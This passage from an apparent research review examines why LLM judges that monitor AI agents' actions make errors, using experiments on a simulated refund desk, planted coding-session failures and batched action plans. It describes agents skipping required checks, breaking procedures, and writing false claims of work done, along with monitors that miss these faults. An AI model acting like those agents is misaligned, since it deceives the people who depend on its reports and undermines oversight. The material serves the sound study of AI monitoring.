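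*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) does something similar with judges of user requests. It adds short explanations of regional terms, or of terms that appeared after the model's training, while keeping the safety policy and the correct label the same. It mainly measures how often the verdict changes, which shows whether the explanation affected the judge. But a changed verdict may be worse than the original, so an experiment on action judges would also need to measure accuracy.

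Another approach is to vary the judge's knowledge while holding its size constant. MedGemma 27B is a version of Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training. In Ghafouri's experiment, it had a paired discrimination of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model, and it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that every other judge caught. Extra domain training therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement. But that training may have weakened the model's general skills, so the comparison can't show that medical knowledge is useless to a judge.

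### From error rates to an interaction

A regression can summarise the results. Let $Y$ be 1 when a verdict is wrong, $S$ be 1 for the large judge and $I$ be 1 when the view includes the fact:

$$\Pr(Y=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 S I$$

In the backup example, $\beta_0$ is 36 points (the small judge's error without the fact), $\beta_1$ is −5 (the effect of size without the fact) and $\beta_2$ is −21 (the effect of the fact on the small judge). The interaction, $\beta_3$, is −5, because the fact removes five more points of error for the large judge than for the small one. The full design adds terms for the other kinds of information, the other sizes and the reasoning budgets.

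An interaction can change size, or even direction, with the scale of measurement. Many analysts use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because equal steps in percentage points mean different things near zero and near 50%. In this invented example, the two scales disagree about which judge benefits more:

| Judge | Error without the fact | Error with the fact | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
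|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Large | 10% | 3% | 7 | 1.28 |

The fact helps the small judge more in percentage points but the large judge more in log-odds, because going from 10% to 3% removes most of the large judge's error. Percentage points are better for a firm that wants to know how many mistakes it would avoid, while log-odds make it easier to compare judges that start from very different error rates. The experimenter should choose the main scale in advance and report both. If the judge that benefits more depends on the scale, the data don't support a general claim about which judge uses information better.

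### Suspicion is not discrimination

A judge can catch more unsafe actions by flagging more actions overall. One of Mohammadi's judges, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty records but also all 100 clean ones. Its paired discrimination was about −0.01.

Extra context can make a judge flag more records but distinguish unsafe from safe ones less well. When Yuan and colleagues added a list of risk types to GPT-4o's instructions, the share of unsafe records it caught rose from 85% to 90%, but the share of safe records it correctly passed fell from 52% to 30%. The gap between its flag rates on unsafe and safe records shrank from 37 points to 20.

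To separate these effects, the regression can predict flags instead of errors. Let $F$ be 1 when the judge flags a case and $U$ be 1 when the case is unsafe:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(F=1)}{\Pr(F=0)} = \alpha_0+\alpha_1 S+\alpha_2 I+\alpha_3 SI + U(\delta_0+\delta_1 S+\delta_2 I+\delta_3 SI)$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe how readily a judge flags safe cases, and the $\delta$ terms describe how much more readily it flags unsafe ones. If the fact only makes judges more likely to flag any case, safe or unsafe, $\alpha_2$ rises and the $\delta$ terms don't change. The key interaction term, $\delta_3$, measures whether the fact improves discrimination between safe and unsafe cases more for the large judge.

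Matched pairs also help detect leaks. Without the deciding fact, the two views in a pair are identical, so both $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ should be close to zero. If they aren't, the fact has probably leaked into the view some other way. But because all judges can only guess without the fact, matched pairs alone will show an interaction whenever the large judge is better with it. Measuring how much size helps when the view contains partial clues also requires ordinary cases.

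The choice of analysis affects how two of Ghafouri's judges compare. With the agent's full record, gpt-oss 120B flagged 96% of faulty runs and 14% of correct ones, while gpt-oss 20B flagged 71% and 1%. The larger model had the higher paired discrimination, 0.77 to 0.69. In log-odds, the gap between the two flag rates is about 5.0 for the larger model and 5.5 for the smaller, but the rates are too rounded to show which gap is really larger. Much of the larger model's higher paired discrimination could therefore come from a greater readiness to flag. But its confidence scores were also better at ranking faulty runs above correct ones (0.93 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance), so it probably does discriminate somewhat better.

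### How many cases it takes

Interactions need more data than simple effects because chance variation in all four cells adds up. If a cell has $n$ cases and an error rate of 25%, the variance of its measured rate is $0.25 \times 0.75 / n$, and with different cases in each cell the variance of the interaction is four times that. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. At the 5% threshold, this requires the true effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of 10 percentage points:

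$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.10^2} \approx 590$$

That is 590 cases per cell, or 2,360 in all. By comparison, about 150 per cell would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of the fact, averaged over both judges. Smaller interactions require many more cases, and the five-point interaction in the folder example would take about 1,940 per cell.

Using the same cases in every cell reduces the number of cases needed. Some cases are hard for every judge in every view, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one cell from another. If the errors in any two cells have correlation $r$, the required number falls to $590(1-r)$. With a correlation of 0.5, 295 cases would be enough for the whole two-by-two experiment. The experimenter can estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

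Adding new cases is more useful than repeating verdicts on the same ones. Ghafouri repeated 10% of the judgements and got the same verdict 93.4% of the time. With that much agreement and a 25% error rate, even unlimited repeats would remove less than a fifth of the variance in a cell, because most of it comes from differences between cases. For the same reason, Ghafouri calculated the margins of error by resampling the 162 underlying tasks rather than the 32,112 verdicts.

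Cases written from a common template aren't fully independent either. Chen and colleagues' 300 pairs belong to 43 template families, about seven pairs per family, so they repeated their main tests by resampling whole families. If the interaction were correlated at 0.1 between cases from the same family, the calculation above would require about 470 cases instead of 295.

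## Which error patterns would point to missing information?

Testing a small and a large judge, each with and without one fact, gives four error rates that together suggest what causes the errors. Each of the four invented grids below uses 100 matched pairs of folder deletions, so a judge that guesses is wrong half the time.

In a pure information deficit, the twins in each pair differ only in whether a backup exists. Both judges guess until they see the backup status, and then both rule well:

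| Judge | Status withheld | Status shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 5% |
| Large | 50% | 5% |

In a pure capability deficit, the twins differ in one line of a script that is always in the view, and the backup status has no bearing on the verdict. Only the large judge can reliably work out which folder the script deletes:

| Judge | Status withheld | Status shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 35% |
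| Large | 5% | 5% |

The two deficits can also occur together. Here the twins again differ in whether a backup exists, but the experimenter supplies the backup program's configuration file instead of a plain statement, and the small judge often misreads it:

| Judge | File withheld | File shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 5% |

In a use failure, the backup status appears in a long listing. Both judges can answer a question about it, but a habit of deferring to the user's request nearly always decides the verdict:

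| Judge | Listing withheld | Listing shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 45% |
| Large | 50% | 45% |

Comparing the cells in a row shows how the fact affects one judge's error, and comparing the cells in a column shows how judge size affects error when both judges see the same information. In the grid with both deficits, showing the file lowers the small judge's error by 15 points and the large judge's by 45, an interaction of −30 points.

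Two of the grids are ambiguous. The use-failure grid would look the same if neither judge could apply the fact. The information-deficit grid would look the same if the configuration file had already been in the view but neither judge could interpret it, because the plain statement would have removed the need to interpret the file. Other patterns in the errors can help settle such cases, though each has its own rival explanation.

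### The fact repairs the error and a placebo doesn't

If a judge errs because it lacks a fact, its verdicts should improve when that fact is added but not when a placebo is added, such as the backup status of another folder. It should also get both twins in a pair right.

The main rival explanation is that the fact was already in the view, but the judge either couldn't derive it or overlooked it and needed a reminder. A placebo about another folder can't rule out either possibility, so the experimenter has to search the original view for the fact.

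In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this kind of search on failures by agents, not judges. They took 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on the AppWorld benchmark, which simulates nine everyday apps, and 30 on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks. They called a failure "incomplete" if the information the agent needed had not yet appeared in the run, and "overlooked" if it had appeared but the agent acted against it.

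| Benchmark | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

If these labels are right, a researcher who fixed ALFWorld failures by stating the needed fact would usually be repeating something the agent had already seen. But the labels are rough. On ALFWorld, a script marked a failure as overlooked whenever the agent had seen the object but then didn't pick it up, treat it or put it in the right place. Bad planning could also cause these failures. On AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels and had a separate category for faulty reasoning.

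An incomplete failure also differs somewhat from a judge's lack of information. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from all applications, deleted it from one and never checked the others. It could have checked them, but most action judges can't look anything up.

In the system that Jiang and colleagues built, a second model reviews every action that would change the environment. It points out relevant facts from earlier in the run, looks up missing ones, and approves or rejects the action. This model is close to an action judge, but it mainly checks whether the action fits the task. Together with some added prompts, it raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate on AppWorld's standard tasks from 63.7% to 78.0%. Because the same model supplies both reminders and new facts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

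More information in general was not enough to raise completion. A prompt that told the agent to survey its environment at the start lowered completion slightly, to 61.9%. That prompt wasn't a true placebo, though, because some of what the agent found was presumably relevant.

### Accuracy doesn't improve with size until the judge sees the fact

When a needed fact is missing, a larger judge should do no better than a smaller one, unless it can pick up clues from the rest of what it is shown. Adding the fact should reduce errors, perhaps more for the larger judge. Similar performance without the fact proves little unless adding the fact reduces errors, because the task may be too hard for every judge tested, or the judges may all share a systematic error.

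The same caution applies when extra reasoning doesn't help. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared 16 models as judges. They scored 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. The researchers had planted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions in real sessions. Each judge saw the whole session and a scoring guide for the relevant kind of failure.

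Turning on extended reasoning raised the small models' rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09. It made almost no difference to the strongest models, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 0.012. The strong judges may have lacked information that more reasoning couldn't supply. Apollo Research instead suggests that they had already done most of the useful reasoning in the detailed, structured rationale that every judge had to write. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because it never varied what the judges saw.

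Extra reasoning can lower performance when facts are missing. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini criticise and revise each action before taking it, and completion on AppWorld's standard tasks fell from 63.7% to 60.1%. In these runs, the model often rejected actions because of false assumptions about the environment. Missing information would explain these rejections, but so would poor judgement about when to trust an assumption.

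### Judges of all sizes miss the same cases

Judges that lack the same fact make the same mistakes only if they also have the same default. Without the backup status, a lenient judge allows both twins and is wrong about the unsafe one, while a cautious judge blocks both and is wrong about the safe one. The two judges share no errors, so counting shared errors would miss their common problem. The experimenter should instead check whether any judge can tell the twins apart.

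Shared errors can also come from shared training. Apollo Research subtracted each judge's score from the reference score for the same session and compared these differences between models. The differences correlated at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. If a fact missing from the sessions had caused most of the errors, it should have affected the Gemini models in the same way. The pattern points instead to scoring habits shared within a family.

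It isn't conclusive, though, because the group of models that produced the reference scores knew which failure had been planted, and the judges didn't. Some of the shared error could come from that missing information or from mistakes in the reference scores. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agreed with the reference (at most 0.90). For an experiment on missing information, failures shared by judges from different companies are better evidence than failures shared within one family. But stronger models tend to agree more across families, so some overlap is normal.

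### The judge is unsure or asks for the fact

When a deciding fact is missing, a good judge should report the gap or request the fact. Confident errors are more likely when a judge misreads a fact it has, but many models make them in both situations.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied this in question answering, where a model answers from retrieved documents. They call a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. People labelled 115 difficult items by this definition, and the researchers recorded how often each model declined to answer or answered wrongly.

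| Model | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 3% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 13% | 62% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 17% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3% | 25% | 56% | 35% |

All five models, which newer ones have long since overtaken, declined to answer much more often when the context was insufficient, so declining is some evidence that information was missing. Confident wrong answers are a poorer guide to the cause. The percentages imply that about 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers came from insufficient contexts, compared with about 18 of Gemma's 34. A confident mistake by Claude was therefore probably due to missing information, while one by Gemma could as easily have been due to weak judgement.

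The models also answered between 8% and 23% of the insufficient items correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute these successes to several causes, including lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and knowledge from training. An action judge that must choose between "allow" and "block" always faces a yes-or-no question, so one correct verdict doesn't show that the view was sufficient.

How often a model declines to answer depends on its training as well as on the facts it has. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples where a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient context. On one benchmark, the trained model declined 2% of questions, down from 12% before training. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents but 52% with them, and they suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.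 Placebo text might likewise stop an action judge from asking for the fact it needs.

Agents have similar trouble stopping when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. On average, the models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the altered ones. A model that completed the sound task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the altered version. Knowing when to stop therefore seems to be a separate skill from doing the task, so a judge could perform well when information is complete but be poor at noticing when something is missing.

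In some of these tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was using its tools. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result but carried on.

For an action judge, the useful measure is how much the frequency of its questions changes when the missing information is supplied. If it questions whether backups exist only when the backup status is missing, it is probably responding to the gap. Questions that are equally frequent with and without the status reflect general caution.

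### The explanation names a gap

A judge's written rationale might include "I can't tell whether a backup exists", which suggests missing information. If it instead includes "the folder is in the nightly backup" when the configuration file excludes that folder, the judge has probably misread the file.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into formal tests for agents. Its system, AgentScope, converts the record of a run into a graph of steps and checks it for ten kinds of failure. It reports "insufficient context" if the agent claims that information is missing and a search of the earlier steps confirms this. It reports "context miss" if the agent claims that information is missing but the search finds it, or if the agent reaches a firm conclusion without citing support.

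The search is a useful check because a model can be wrong about what it has seen. But an agent that never mentions a gap can't trigger the test for insufficient context, however little it knows, and neither can a judge that silently assumes a backup exists. An unsupported conclusion isn't a clear sign of a context miss either, since the judge may have had no evidence to cite.

Asking another model to name the cause is not reliable either. Bi and colleagues planted failures in 303 successful runs and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to find and classify them. The models named the right type in only 18% to 21% of runs. AgentScope scored 42% to 46%, but a run counted as correct if any of the types it suggested was right.

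Rationales are more informative when they mention the deciding fact but the verdict does not reflect it. In one case from Apollo Research, an agent told to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but called its impact trivial and scored it 2 out of 10. The reference score was 8, and two GPT models gave it 7. More facts about the session probably would not have changed Claude's score, but clearer information about the norms might have, if Claude was using a different standard of severity.

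Across the 16 judges, the length of a judge's rationales had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the average size of its scoring errors.

### Informed people with the same view make the same errors

If well-informed people see exactly what the judge saw and still can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones, the view probably lacks necessary information. But they may have failed because they were tired, hurried or unfamiliar with the software, and human approvers of agent actions make careless mistakes too. Success is more decisive. If even one person can reliably tell the safe and unsafe twins apart, the view was sufficient, so the judge's errors on those cases must come from a capability deficit or a use failure.

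An experimenter can also ask people whether the view is sufficient, without asking for a verdict. The annotators in *Sufficient Context* did this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time after seeing one example, so a model could do some of this labelling. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a wrong one. Under that definition, a bare deletion command may seem sufficient because "block" is a plausible answer. For safety verdicts, a sufficient view should also rule out the opposite verdict.

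### The error persists across repeated samples

An error that persists across samples could come from missing information or from a consistent bias. A majority vote can remove random slips, but it corrects neither of these. Judges can also repeat the same miss in every sample when the fact is visible, so persistence alone doesn't show that information was missing.

Apollo Research found that averaging repeated scores from one model barely improved the accuracy of most judges. Averaging scores from different models worked better because their biases partly cancelled out. The best single judge had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and the best group of three had 0.92. This small gain is probably an overestimate, since the researchers chose the group and measured its performance on the same data.

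A vote among action judges from several companies is still a useful test. If the vote can tell the twins apart where a single judge can't, the single judge failed because of weak judgement. If the vote also fails, the cause remains unknown.

### The fact is inside the model but doesn't decide the outcome

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model registered a fact by using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover "no backup exists" from a judge that allowed the deletion, the judge took in the fact, but the probe doesn't show that the fact influenced the verdict.

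*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this gap in three open-weight models that were choosing actions. In each scenario, a policy prohibited an action that was otherwise possible. The researchers asked each model for a safety judgement and separately measured which action it preferred. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the prohibited action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

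The models still carried the safety information when they chose an action. A probe trained on their internal activity while they judged safety could still rank safe and unsafe cases while they chose, with scores of 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. These were the best scores from any layer, so they may be somewhat too high.

Chen and colleagues then pushed the judgements towards "block" by altering the models' internal activity. At the main strength tested, this had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the preferred action as an alteration designed to change the action directly. But writing "block" into the prompt as an explicit verdict strongly affected the choice.

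These results show that finding a fact inside a model isn't enough to diagnose a failure to use it. The experimenter also needs to know whether the judge can apply the fact and whether changing the fact changes the verdict. The results don't show that action judges fail to use information they contain, because an action judge's output is itself the safety judgement.

### A rule for choosing between the diagnoses

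No single pattern above can establish the cause of an error, but four checks together usually can:

1. Search the original view for the deciding fact, including any material from which an informed person could derive it.
2. Add the fact as a plain sentence to both twins in each pair, and run a placebo version.
3. In a new session, ask the judge directly what the fact is. Then state the fact in a short, simple case and ask for a verdict.
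4. Give the original view to strong judges from several companies and to informed people.

The direct question belongs in a new session because it could draw the judge's attention to a fact it had overlooked. The short case in the same step tests whether a judge that has the fact can apply it.

| Diagnosis | Fact in the original view? | Adding the plain fact | Direct question and short case | Others with the original view |
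|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information deficit | No | Repairs the verdicts, and a placebo doesn't | Can't know the fact, but applies it correctly | Can't tell the twins apart |
| Capability deficit | Yes | May help by sparing the judge an inference | Fails at least one | Some can tell them apart |
| Use failure | Yes | May help as a reminder | Passes both | Some can tell them apart |
| Both deficits | No | Helps strong judges more than weak ones | Can't know the fact, and applies it badly | Can't tell the twins apart |

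Diagnosing an information deficit requires all four entries in its row. The strongest single piece of evidence is that adding the fact corrects the error, but this can also happen with a capability deficit or a use failure. Six other patterns each add some support: flat accuracy across model sizes, misses shared between models, hesitation, a rationale that names a gap, human failure, and errors that persist across samples. None of these is enough without both the correction and the search of the view.

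The most important evidence of a capability deficit is that the judge fails the question or the short case. If a larger judge succeeds on the same view, the information was there, but the smaller judge may only have overlooked it. In a use failure, the judge gets both the question and the short case right but still gives the wrong verdict on the full case. If a habit seems responsible, relabelling its trigger is a further check.

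If any judge or person can reliably tell the twins apart using only the original view, that alone rules out an information deficit. "Reliably" here means more often than chance would explain, given how many judges the experimenter tried. If the checks conflict, as when the fact is absent but adding it corrects no judge's errors, the cause remains undetermined, and the experimenter may have picked the wrong fact.

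## What changes when the judge sees the agent's steps and the environment's state?

Seeing an agent's steps lets a judge catch faults that the final reply doesn't reveal, but a small judge can still miss faults that the steps clearly show. The clearest evidence of both comes from *trajectory-judge*, in which Mohammadi varied how much of a simulated customer-support desk's records a judge saw. Fewer experiments test whether judges benefit from inspecting the system an agent acted on, and the largest of them also changed the judge's instructions and the amount of computation.

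### A support desk where every fault is known

Each case at the support desk begins with a customer who wants a refund. The agent has seven tools, including ones that look up the order, check eligibility and issue the refund. A written procedure requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility before it issues a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the customer isn't eligible, and its reply may state only what the tools have returned. The software doesn't enforce this procedure and will issue a refund even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, so an agent can reach the correct outcome without following the required steps.

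Mohammadi wrote a fixed script that handles every case correctly, then made faulty copies by changing one step and rerunning the sequence. Each faulty record therefore contains the tool results that the simulated desk actually returned. The process produced 100 clean records and 300 faulty ones, 50 of each type below. The labels are exact because Mohammadi introduced every fault deliberately.

| Fault | What the agent does wrong | Right refund or escalation anyway? | Final reply changed? |
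|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | Always | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Always | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund was due | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price when the check authorised less | Never | No |
| Early stop | Stops before it refunds or escalates | Never | Yes |
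| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Always | Yes |

An evaluation that checks only the outcome would pass every fault marked "always". Such faults also occur beyond this desk. Mohammadi cites *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which evaluates agents by procedure as well as result and reports that some agents succeeded on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench by breaking the rules they were supposed to follow.

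The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. In one configuration it received only the request and the agent's final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the case. In the other it received every step with its result, and had to check each step against the procedure. Both prompts included the full procedure and the list of fault types.

### Why a hidden fault gives zero paired discrimination

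Four of the six fault types leave the final reply exactly as it was in the clean record. For these, the judge that sees only the reply gets the same prompt for a faulty record $\tau$ as for its clean twin $\tau_0$. The same prompt gives the same chance of a flag:

$$V(\tau)=V(\tau_0)\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau))-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau_0))=0$$

The difference on the right is the expected paired discrimination. It is zero for any judge that bases its verdicts on this view alone, however capable the model is. Only a judge with another source of information, such as access to the refund database, could do better. In Mohammadi's first runs, the judge gave the same verdict, stated confidence and explanation for both cases in each of the 151 such pairs.

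Yet the same judge flagged 34% of the wrong-tool faults, 34% of the invented arguments, 74% of the skipped checks and 76% of the ignored results. These figures reflect a tendency to flag refunds in general rather than an ability to spot improper ones. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, even though its prompt included a warning that not seeing the steps was no evidence of failure. It flagged none of the 50 clean records where the agent escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and ignored results occur only in cases where a refund is due, which is why the judge seemed to catch more of them.

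Even when the faults are sorted by their consequences, the judge seems to detect some that it can't see. It flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that didn't, as if more harmful faults left more traces in the reply. But 55 of its 105 flags on faults that spoiled the outcome were on records whose prompts were identical to those of their clean twins. After Mohammadi subtracted the flags on clean twins, the two figures fell to +0.39 and +0.05. All the remaining discrimination came from early stops and invented promises, the two fault types that change the reply.

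### Seeing the steps and checking them

The follow-up experiment crossed the two views with the two instructions. Mohammadi published the predictions before the runs began and paired every fault with a clean twin. The last three columns give the paired discrimination.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | Clean records flagged | Four types with unchanged reply | Early stops | Invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
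| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

The −0.01 comes from a single pair out of 200, on which the judge gave different verdicts to identical prompts. Otherwise, the reply-only rows are zero for the hidden faults, as they had to be when the prompts in each pair were identical. When the judge saw all the steps and was instructed to check them, it flagged every hidden fault and no clean records.

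Telling the judge to check each step did not help when it couldn't see the steps, but added 0.31 when it could. Showing the steps helped more when the judge was told to check the procedure (1.01) than when it was told to assess the reply (0.69).

For these four types, the gain from zero must come from new facts, since without the steps the two inputs were identical.

The further gain from +0.69 to +1.00 is harder to interpret. When the judge saw all the steps but was asked to assess the reply, it caught all 100 skipped checks and ignored results, 32 of the 50 invented arguments and only 6 of the 50 wrong tools. But it had been told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, and looking up an order twice doesn't harm the reply. A judge that passed those records was arguably following its instructions, while the labels were based on a stricter standard. At least part of the 0.31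 gain therefore comes from telling the judge which standard to apply, and doesn't necessarily mean that the judge got better at finding faults.

### An invented promise in plain view

The judge detected invented promises almost equally well with and without the steps. To create these faults, Mohammadi added one of four false sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." A judge can check this claim only if it sees all the steps, where no tool result mentions a subscription. In the first runs, the paired discrimination was +0.16 without the steps and +0.18 with them.

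Even the +0.18 comes mostly from one sentence. The judge with all the steps caught a false promise of a voucher in all 8 records, but it caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42. In one record with the cancelled subscription, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and returned a verdict of "clean" with 0.92 confidence.

The judge seems to have read the replies. In 39 of its 41 misses, its explanation discussed the reply, and at least 11 of those explanations mentioned the false claim and accepted it. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but in those 11 cases the judge had evidently read the claim.

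Mohammadi also ran the judge three times per record with some randomness and took a majority vote. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those misses, none of the three runs flagged the record, and in the other ten only one did. Flagging a record whenever any run did would have caught 36% of the invented promises, but would also have flagged 2% of clean records.

These misses are either capability deficits or use failures. The judge had both the evidence and the standard, because the procedure in the prompt included the rule that replies may assert only what the tools have returned. Asking the judge directly whether any tool result mentions a subscription would have helped to tell the two apart, but Mohammadi didn't do this. Mohammadi concedes that the experiment can't separate the model's capacity from the effect of the prompt, since neither instruction solved the problem.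 A separate prompt that asked the judge only to check the reply against the tool results might have done better.

### How far the support-desk results carry

Every figure comes from one simulated desk and two small models that Mohammadi ran locally, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The zero for hidden faults holds for any judge with that view, but the other figures may not transfer to larger models or other tasks. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean records, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At a rate of 3.6%, nearly half of its flags would be wrong if 5% of real records were faulty.

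The 8B model's results show why capacity and prompting are hard to separate. It flagged nearly all records, whether or not they contained a fault. But in 222 of its 297 correct flags it also named the faulty step, whereas always naming the same step would have been right about a third of the time. So it had some information about where the faults were. A different prompt might have helped it use that information, but Mohammadi tried only one with this model.

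Planted faults may also differ from those that agents make. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped early. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. The flag rate was therefore about 38 percentage points higher for faulty cases than for sound ones with the steps, and 46 points higher without them. Seeing the steps led the judge to flag fewer cases but didn't make it better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

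That comparison is too small to count against the main result. It has no clean twins, and the same model served as both agent and judge. The checker also can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, and all four supposed false alarms from the judge that saw the steps were on records where the agent had repeated a call. But the seven faults that this judge missed were of a kind Mohammadi had never planted. In each case, the agent looked up the order, took no further action, and wrote a reply that implied the case was resolved.

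### When the results of earlier actions are missing

A judge that rules before an action runs may see the planned steps but not what they will return. To measure the effect of this gap, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, paired correct plans with faulty copies in which they had replaced one action that changes data with a wrong one. The plans were for a retail support agent and for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Of the 200 faulty retail plans, 100 had a wrong detail (such as an exchange for a variant the user hadn't requested), 60 made a change nobody had asked for, and 40 altered something that belonged to another customer. The researchers tested each wrong action and kept only those the system would accept, so no error message could reveal the fault.

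The judge had to approve or reject a batch of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 planned actions, with the altered one always last. It saw the results of everything before the batch, but nothing in the batch had run yet. In a batch of eight, the judge therefore lacked the results of the first seven actions, which are facts about the environment's state, such as who owns an order. If one of those seven was a lookup of the customer's orders, the judge couldn't check whether the order number in the last action was right.

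The results below are for two of the six judges on retail plans. The score is calculated the same way as paired discrimination.

| Actions in the batch | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty rejected | Clean rejected | Score | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty rejected | Clean rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.346 | 99% | 3% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.602 | 100% | 19% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.347 | 100% | 32% | 0.677 |
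| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.108 | 100% | 74% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |

With larger batches, both judges ended up rejecting nearly every plan, so their better results on the faulty plans don't show better judgement. All six judges did best with one or two actions in both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell to zero with eight retail actions, from 0.858 with one. The prompt had told the judges never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, and to reject a plan only for a specific fault they could name.

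Prompt length can't explain the decline, because larger batches leave out more results and so have shorter prompts. When Han and colleagues put the withheld results back, Llama's score for eight actions rose from 0.035 to 0.490. This recovered about 80% of the drop from its best score of 0.602, so most of the loss came from missing facts. The rest may come from having to review more actions at once.

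More results didn't always help, however. Llama scored higher with two actions than with one, even though it saw one fewer result. The rates for clean retail plans are rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only about 31 distinct plans. The decline was gentler in AppWorld, where Llama's score fell from 0.501 for one action to 0.305 for five. Still, the experiment is directly relevant to practice, because some companies deliberately withhold tool results from their judges.

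### Enough to see a failure, too little to trace it

Whether a view is sufficient depends on the question the judge has to answer. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) separated two questions about agent systems' logs: whether something went wrong and which step caused it. They planted faults whose effects appear only later in a run, then showed models either the full log or a reduced version. Some reduced versions kept only metadata or followed common formats for recording software activity, such as OpenTelemetry.

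With the reduced logs, the models still detected failures with F1 scores of 99.5% to 100%. But they correctly identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases, compared with 33.8% to 97.2% with the full log, depending on the model.

Zhu and Pu's results are what we would expect if judges both lacked information and differed in skill. When they removed the content of the agent's decisions, every model's accuracy at finding the origin fell to zero, so even the best model could not make up for the missing content. With the full log, the models had the same facts but still differed by 63 points, which must be due to how well they used those facts. Removing the record of where each piece of data came from also caused large losses, but their size varied by model, which suggests that some models could partly reconstruct that record.

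The benchmark also includes pairs of identical logs whose faults began at different steps. These pairs extend Mohammadi's argument from detecting a fault to locating it. A model that names the same step for both logs is right about at most one of them, so the sound response is that the evidence is insufficient. The benchmark scores such abstentions separately.

### Letting the judge look for itself

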